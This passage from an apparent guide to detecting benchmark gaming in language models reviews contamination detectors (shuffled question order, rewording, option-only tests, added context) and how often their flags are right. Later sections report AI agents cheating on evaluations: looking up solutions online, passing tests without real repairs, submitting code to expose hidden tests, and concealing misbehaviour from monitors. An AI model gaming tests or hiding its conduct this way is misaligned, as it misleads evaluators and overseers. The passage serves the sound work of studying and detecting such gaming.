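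When each item has its own consequences, the limit should apply to flips. If a judge grades 10,000 pupils' answers, a flip rate 3.5 percentage points above the repeat-run baseline means about 350 more changed grades. A school might reject that even if the average grade stayed the same, while a developer comparing two models might accept it.

The threshold should also depend on what happens after a flag. If the next step is only to rerun the test on new questions, a false flag does little harm and the 5% level is reasonable. An evaluator who plans to remove a model from a leaderboard needs stronger evidence, including a shift that is large enough to matter and remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. Publishing the shift, its interval and the number of flips in each direction lets readers apply their own thresholds.

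## What a flag says about gaming

A flag shows that a score depends on something that should not affect it. This can happen because someone gamed the benchmark, but it can also happen with a model that nobody has tuned to the test. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to know how each kind of gaming would change the results, and what else could produce the same pattern.

### Four routes to an inflated score

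| Route | Expected pattern | Innocent cause of the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test | The published order and wording give the best results | The changed questions are harder |
| Reporting the best of several setups | The reported setup beats most other reasonable ones | The setup happens to suit the model |
| Exploiting a judge's habits | The score falls when another judge grades the same answers | The judges value different things |
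| Behaving differently in a recognised test | The score changes with the test cue while the instructions stay the same | The cue changes how the model reads the request |

A model trained on the test questions may recall the answers instead of working them out. Recall should work best with the exact wording used in training, so rewording the questions should lower the model's score.

Suppose a developer tries ten equally reasonable setups and reports only the best score. If the scores are independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the ten will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the developer can expect to report about 82.3%. The expected gain over the mean is 0.8 points with two setups and 3.8 points with 100. An outside evaluator who picks another setup at random will get 80% on average and may flag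 the drop, even though the model has never seen the test.

A developer can also train a model to write in a style that a particular judge scores highly. Swapping the order of two answers won't reveal this, because the style moves with the answer. Scores from human graders or from a judge with different biases are more likely to show that the answers haven't improved.

Checking whether a model behaves differently in a recognised test requires the controls for evaluation awareness described earlier.

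Most of the published detectors look for training on the test.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions in the published file to test for contamination. This order is usually arbitrary, so a model that was never trained on the file should not assign it a higher probability than any other order. A model that was trained on the file several times may have learned which question follows which.

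The evaluator joins the questions into one long text and calculates how probable the model considers it. The evaluator then shuffles the questions $m$ times and repeats the calculation. If $k$ of the shuffled texts are more probable than the published one, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

If a model assigns the published order a higher probability than all 99 shuffles, p = 0.01. A model that has never seen the file would produce this result only once in 100 tests on average. The model doesn't have to answer any questions, so the method can detect exposure without relying on a change in the score.

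This version can't produce a p-value below $1/(m+1)$, so very strong evidence would require a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the file into sections and compare the published order of each with the average of several shuffled orders. They then test whether the published order is more probable on average across the sections.

To check the method, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary text mixed with ten test sets. The sectioned version missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In a further experiment, the threshold for detection was around four copies.

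The method can wrongly flag a model if the published order isn't arbitrary, for example because the file contains numbered items or places duplicates together. Oren and colleagues ran it on MMLU with two models that could not have been trained on the benchmark: GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and BioMedLM, which was trained only on medical literature. The method flagged at least one of them on 14 of the 57 subject files, so the researchers excluded those files before testing other models.

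They found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models of the time. The smallest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on the easier ARC questions, was borderline given the number of tests.

A developer who shuffled or paraphrased the questions before training on them would probably escape detection, so the method is better at catching accidental contamination than deliberate gaming. The evaluator also needs the model's probabilities for a given text, which the provider of a closed model may not supply. A positive result proves that the model depends on the file, but it doesn't prove that the model's score rose. Oren and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single copy of a test set barely affected performance.

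### Rewording the questions

In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) look for a change in the score itself. Their program, the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector (C-BOD), uses a language model to rephrase every question but leaves the answer options unchanged. The tested model answers both versions. The program then applies McNemar's test and flags the model if its accuracy is significantly lower on the rephrased questions.

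Of the 32 models tested on MMLU, 27 (84%) raised a flag with one set of rephrased questions. The paper's best-known result is an average drop of 2.75%, measured relative to each model's original score. GPT-4o's fall from 83.9% to 81.5%, for example, is 2.4 points, or a relative drop of 2.9%. The 2.75% average includes only the open models with a significant change, and the average across all 27 open models was 2.15%. Some entries in the results also conflict. For Gemma-12B, one column shows accuracy rising slightly after rephrasing, while another shows a loss of 320 correct answers.

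Cohen-Inger and colleagues interpret a flag as evidence of overfitting, meaning that the model relies on the benchmark's exact wording. But a sample as large as MMLU makes even very small drops statistically significant. With 14,000 questions and a flip rate of 15%, a drop of 0.64 points is enough for a flag. Llama-8B was flagged after losing 0.7 points.

Some of the rephrased questions are also harder than the originals or differ in meaning. One original question asks which option is not a characteristic of bacteria. The rephrased version asks which option "fails to represent a defining trait of bacterial organisms", although a characteristic need not be a defining trait. In a mathematics question, the original divides 7 by the reciprocal of an integer, which is the same as multiplying 7 by the integer. The rephrased version divides 7 by the integer. The paper presents both pairs as examples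 of overfitting.

The researchers used a reasoning model to check the rephrasings and corrected the 1–2% that it judged to have errors or to be too different from the original. But the open models lost only about 200 correct answers each on average, or 1.4% of the questions, so even a small number of remaining errors could matter. The program also inserted distracting phrases, which can make a question harder for a model that has never seen the original.

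More accurate models tended to lose more after rephrasing, which the researchers consider a sign that high scores depend on familiar wording. A simpler explanation is that these models had more reliable answers to lose. Suppose every model answers some questions reliably and picks at random among four options on the rest, and rephrasing makes it pick at random on 4% of the questions it had answered reliably. A model that reliably answers 20% of questions scores 40% and loses 0.6 points, or 1.5% of its score. A model that reliably answers 80% scores 85% and loses 2.4 points, or 2.8%. The stronger model has the larger drop even though both are equally sensitive to wording.

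The missing comparison is with new questions rephrased in the same way. If a model's score drops just as much on those, the model is sensitive to wording in general or the rephrased questions are harder. Cohen-Inger and colleagues report similar trends on GPQA, which they chose partly because its questions were less likely to be in training data. This is slight evidence against contamination as the main cause of the drops on MMLU.

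### Leaving out the question

A model that can pick the right answer without seeing the question may have memorised the item. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models only the answer options from six benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks how a short passage continues, InternLM-2.5-7B was right 74.9% of the time from the options alone, compared with 89.2% when it also saw the passage and 25% expected from guessing.

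Shuffling the options moved the models' average on ARC-Challenge only from 38.4% to 38.2%, so a preference for certain answer positions did not explain these results. But when Cao and colleagues replaced each question's wrong options with those from other questions, Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They suggest that models had memorised particular combinations of options.

However, the options themselves can contain clues, as in the legal benchmark described earlier. If the choices are 12, 120, 1,200 and 125, a test-taker can guess 120, because each of the others looks like a mistake someone might make when calculating it. Replacing the wrong options removes that clue too.

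A training experiment provides better evidence. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on questions from 15 MMLU subjects and held out another 15. When the model was shown only the answer options, training raised its accuracy from 30.8% to 63.1% on the subjects it had trained on and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the others. Memorising items can therefore produce high scores from the options alone, but the model also learned something about the benchmark that helped on subjects it had not trained on.

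A detector based on this shuffles the options four ways, leaves out the question, and flags the item if the model picks the right answer at least twice. In a test with 5,000 contaminated items and 5,000 clean ones, it found 84.7% of the contaminated items, and 76.4% of the items it flagged were contaminated.

These numbers imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 26% of the clean items. A model that guessed at random would also get at least two out of four right 26% of the time. Half of the items in this test were contaminated. If only one in ten had been, about three-quarters of the flags would have been false. Requiring all four answers to be right would reduce false flags to about 5% of the clean items, but the detector would find only 58% of the contaminated ones.

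All the contaminated items in this test came from HellaSwag and all the clean ones from MMLU, so differences between the two benchmarks may have affected the result. Cao and colleagues also left out chat models, which may refuse to answer when given no question, so an evaluator can't assume the detector works on most commercial models.

Passing either C-BOD or the option-only detector doesn't rule out contamination, because the two checks rely on different signs of memorisation. C-BOD rewords the question, so it can detect memorisation only if the rewording disrupts it. It never changes the options, so a model that had memorised those could pass. The option-only detector works if the options alone are enough to trigger what the model memorised. A model that had memorised the link between a question and its answer might therefore pass the option-only test and fail C-BOD.

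### Changing the context

Two methods from 2026 look for unusual reactions to extra or missing context. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures what it calls contamination sensitivity. In the baseline, one copy of a model passes on a question as completely as possible, and a second copy answers without seeing the original. In the other condition, one to nine copies each delete details, rewrite the question and add irrelevant text, and the answering copy receives all their versions together.

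Damaging a question shouldn't make it easier, so if a model's score rises above the baseline, Song and colleagues suspect that the fragments have triggered recall of the original. They tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions. Five of the 12 beat the baseline with one damaged version, ten did with eight versions, and eight did with nine.

The study counts any gain, however small. With one damaged version, 22% of answers switched between right and wrong. At that rate, chance alone would typically move a model's score on 100 questions by almost 5 points, so it isn't surprising that five of the 12 scores rose.

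Chance is a less convincing explanation for the results with nine versions, where 180 answers across all the models improved and 116 got worse. But nine damaged versions can contain more of the question than one. If each version drops a random quarter of the details, almost every detail will survive in at least one of the nine. The baseline also depends on a single rewrite, which may lose information, and a version's wording may make one answer look more likely. Song and colleagues acknowledge that several versions can complement one another, but they assume this effect is small. Running the procedure on newly written questions would test that assumption.

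Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, add a neutral sentence before each question. A problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace might begin with a remark about tourists at a castle. They sample 30 answers with and without such additions and measure the difference between the two sets, $D$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cross-contextual consistency is then

$$C3 = 1 - D$$

More consistent answers were more likely to be correct. Consistency separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.917 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, but only 0.597 on high-school statistics questions from MMLU.

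Wu and colleagues call an item "brittle" if models' accuracy on it is above the median for all items but their consistency is below the median. They suggest that such items may be a sign that a benchmark has leaked into training data. But because the cut-off for consistency is the median, half of the items will count as inconsistent even if none has leaked. Wu and colleagues also average the results over 16 models, so a brittle item doesn't show which model, if any, has seen it.

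A leaked item also might not be brittle, because a model that has memorised the answer thoroughly might repeat it whatever sentence comes first. Comparing brittle items with items known to be in a model's training data would help to settle this, but Wu and colleagues don't report doing so.

### How many flagged models are gamed

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose that developers have gamed the benchmark with 10 of 100 models, and that a detector flags 80% of those models but also 30% of the others, for reasons such as harder paraphrases. It would flag 8 models correctly and 27 wrongly.

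| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not gamed | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 35 flags (23%) are correct. A flag therefore raises the probability of gaming from 10% to 23%, which is a good reason to investigate but not to accuse anyone. Without a flag, the probability falls to 3%, so passing is also informative, but only about the kinds of gaming that the check can detect.

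These numbers are invented, and the true share of gamed models is unknown. The result depends heavily on the false flag rate. If the check flagged only 5% of the models that weren't gamed, it would raise 4.5 false flags on average instead of 27, and 64% of all flags would be correct.

A second check would also help if its errors were independent of the first check's. With the original rates, an average of 6.4 gamed models and 8.1 others would be flagged by both checks, so 44% of the models with two flags would be gamed. But two checks that reword the questions will probably make the same mistakes, because a model that is sensitive to wording for reasons other than gaming would be likely to fail both.

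A check that flags almost every model can't distinguish well between them. C-BOD flagged 84% of the models on MMLU. If 10% of those models were gamed and C-BOD caught every one, a flag would raise the probability of gaming only from 10% to 12%. An evaluator could learn more from the size of the drop. If most models of similar ability lose about 2 points after rewording and one loses 8, that model is worth investigating further.

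### Cheating that passes the checks

A model that finds the answer on the internet can do so regardless of how the question is worded, where it comes in the queue, or what kind of user asks it. Its score may be completely stable because the cheating works every time.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, looked for such cases in records of its own agent evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps to complete a task. A program based on a language model searched the records, and people checked every case of successful cheating that Hamin and Edelman report.

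| Benchmark | Form of cheating | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Finding solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on vulnerable software) | Crashing the server without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

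The figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. They also average over different models and numbers of attempts, so they don't give the effect on any one model's score. CAISI found that several models had exploited the same loopholes in CVE-Bench, which rewording the tasks would not have closed. Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess a Cybench solution at least once, but no guess succeeded.

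A model can't have been trained on questions written after its release, but this kind of cheating is still possible. As CAISI points out, a model with internet access can look up the solution to a new task if someone has published it. A solution may also have been left in the test environment by accident.

The effect on a score can be very large. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent program. Some of the model's submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

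METR's usual method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

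The estimate changed by a factor of more than 20 without any change to queue position, presentation order, framing or user persona. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a sensitivity check might still catch some cheating. If a model cheated under one wording and worked honestly under another, its result might flip. That would give the evaluator a flag, but they would need to read the records to find the cause.

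### What to collect after a flag

Testing a model on new questions is the most direct way to check whether it memorised the published ones, but the new questions may be harder. The evaluator can estimate the difference in difficulty by running both sets on models that can't have seen the published test, such as models released before it. If the flagged model's score falls by 6 points on the new questions and the older models' scores fall by 4, only 2 points need another explanation.

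The new set also has to be large. Suppose a model scores 85% on 500 published questions and 79% on 500 new ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 11 points. The interval is this wide because the evaluator can't pair results from two sets of different questions.

To separate memory from ordinary sensitivity to wording, the evaluator can reword both sets, as in this invented example.

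| | Original wording | Reworded | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published questions | 85% | 81% | 4 points |
| New questions | 80% | 79% | 1 point |

The extra 3-point loss on the published questions suggests that the model had memorised their wording. If it had lost 4 points on both sets, the flag would not have been evidence of memorisation.

Transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and which tools it used, can show whether the model looked up answers or attacked the grader. CAISI recommends searching them with AI tools to support human review. They are less useful for detecting memorised answers, because a model can recall an answer and still write a plausible derivation. A transcript with no signs of gaming may also become weaker evidence over time. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol concealing misbehaviour and warns that later models could learn to evade monitoring.

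Searching the training data can show whether it contains the questions, but this usually requires the developer's cooperation. Alzahrani and colleagues could not resolve the case of Yi-6b for this reason. A match can also be misleading. Oren and colleagues give the example of SQuAD, a reading test that uses passages from Wikipedia. Almost any model will have trained on those passages, but not necessarily on the questions. A search for exact text can also miss paraphrases and discussions of the solutions. If the search finds some of the questions but not others, the evaluator can compare the model's accuracy on the two groups, allowing for any difference in difficulty.

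None of this would reveal that a developer had reported the best of several setups. To check for that, the evaluator needs a list of every setup the developer tried, with its score, and can then choose one setup before running it on new questions. If a developer suspected of exploiting a judge denies it, human graders can compare a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
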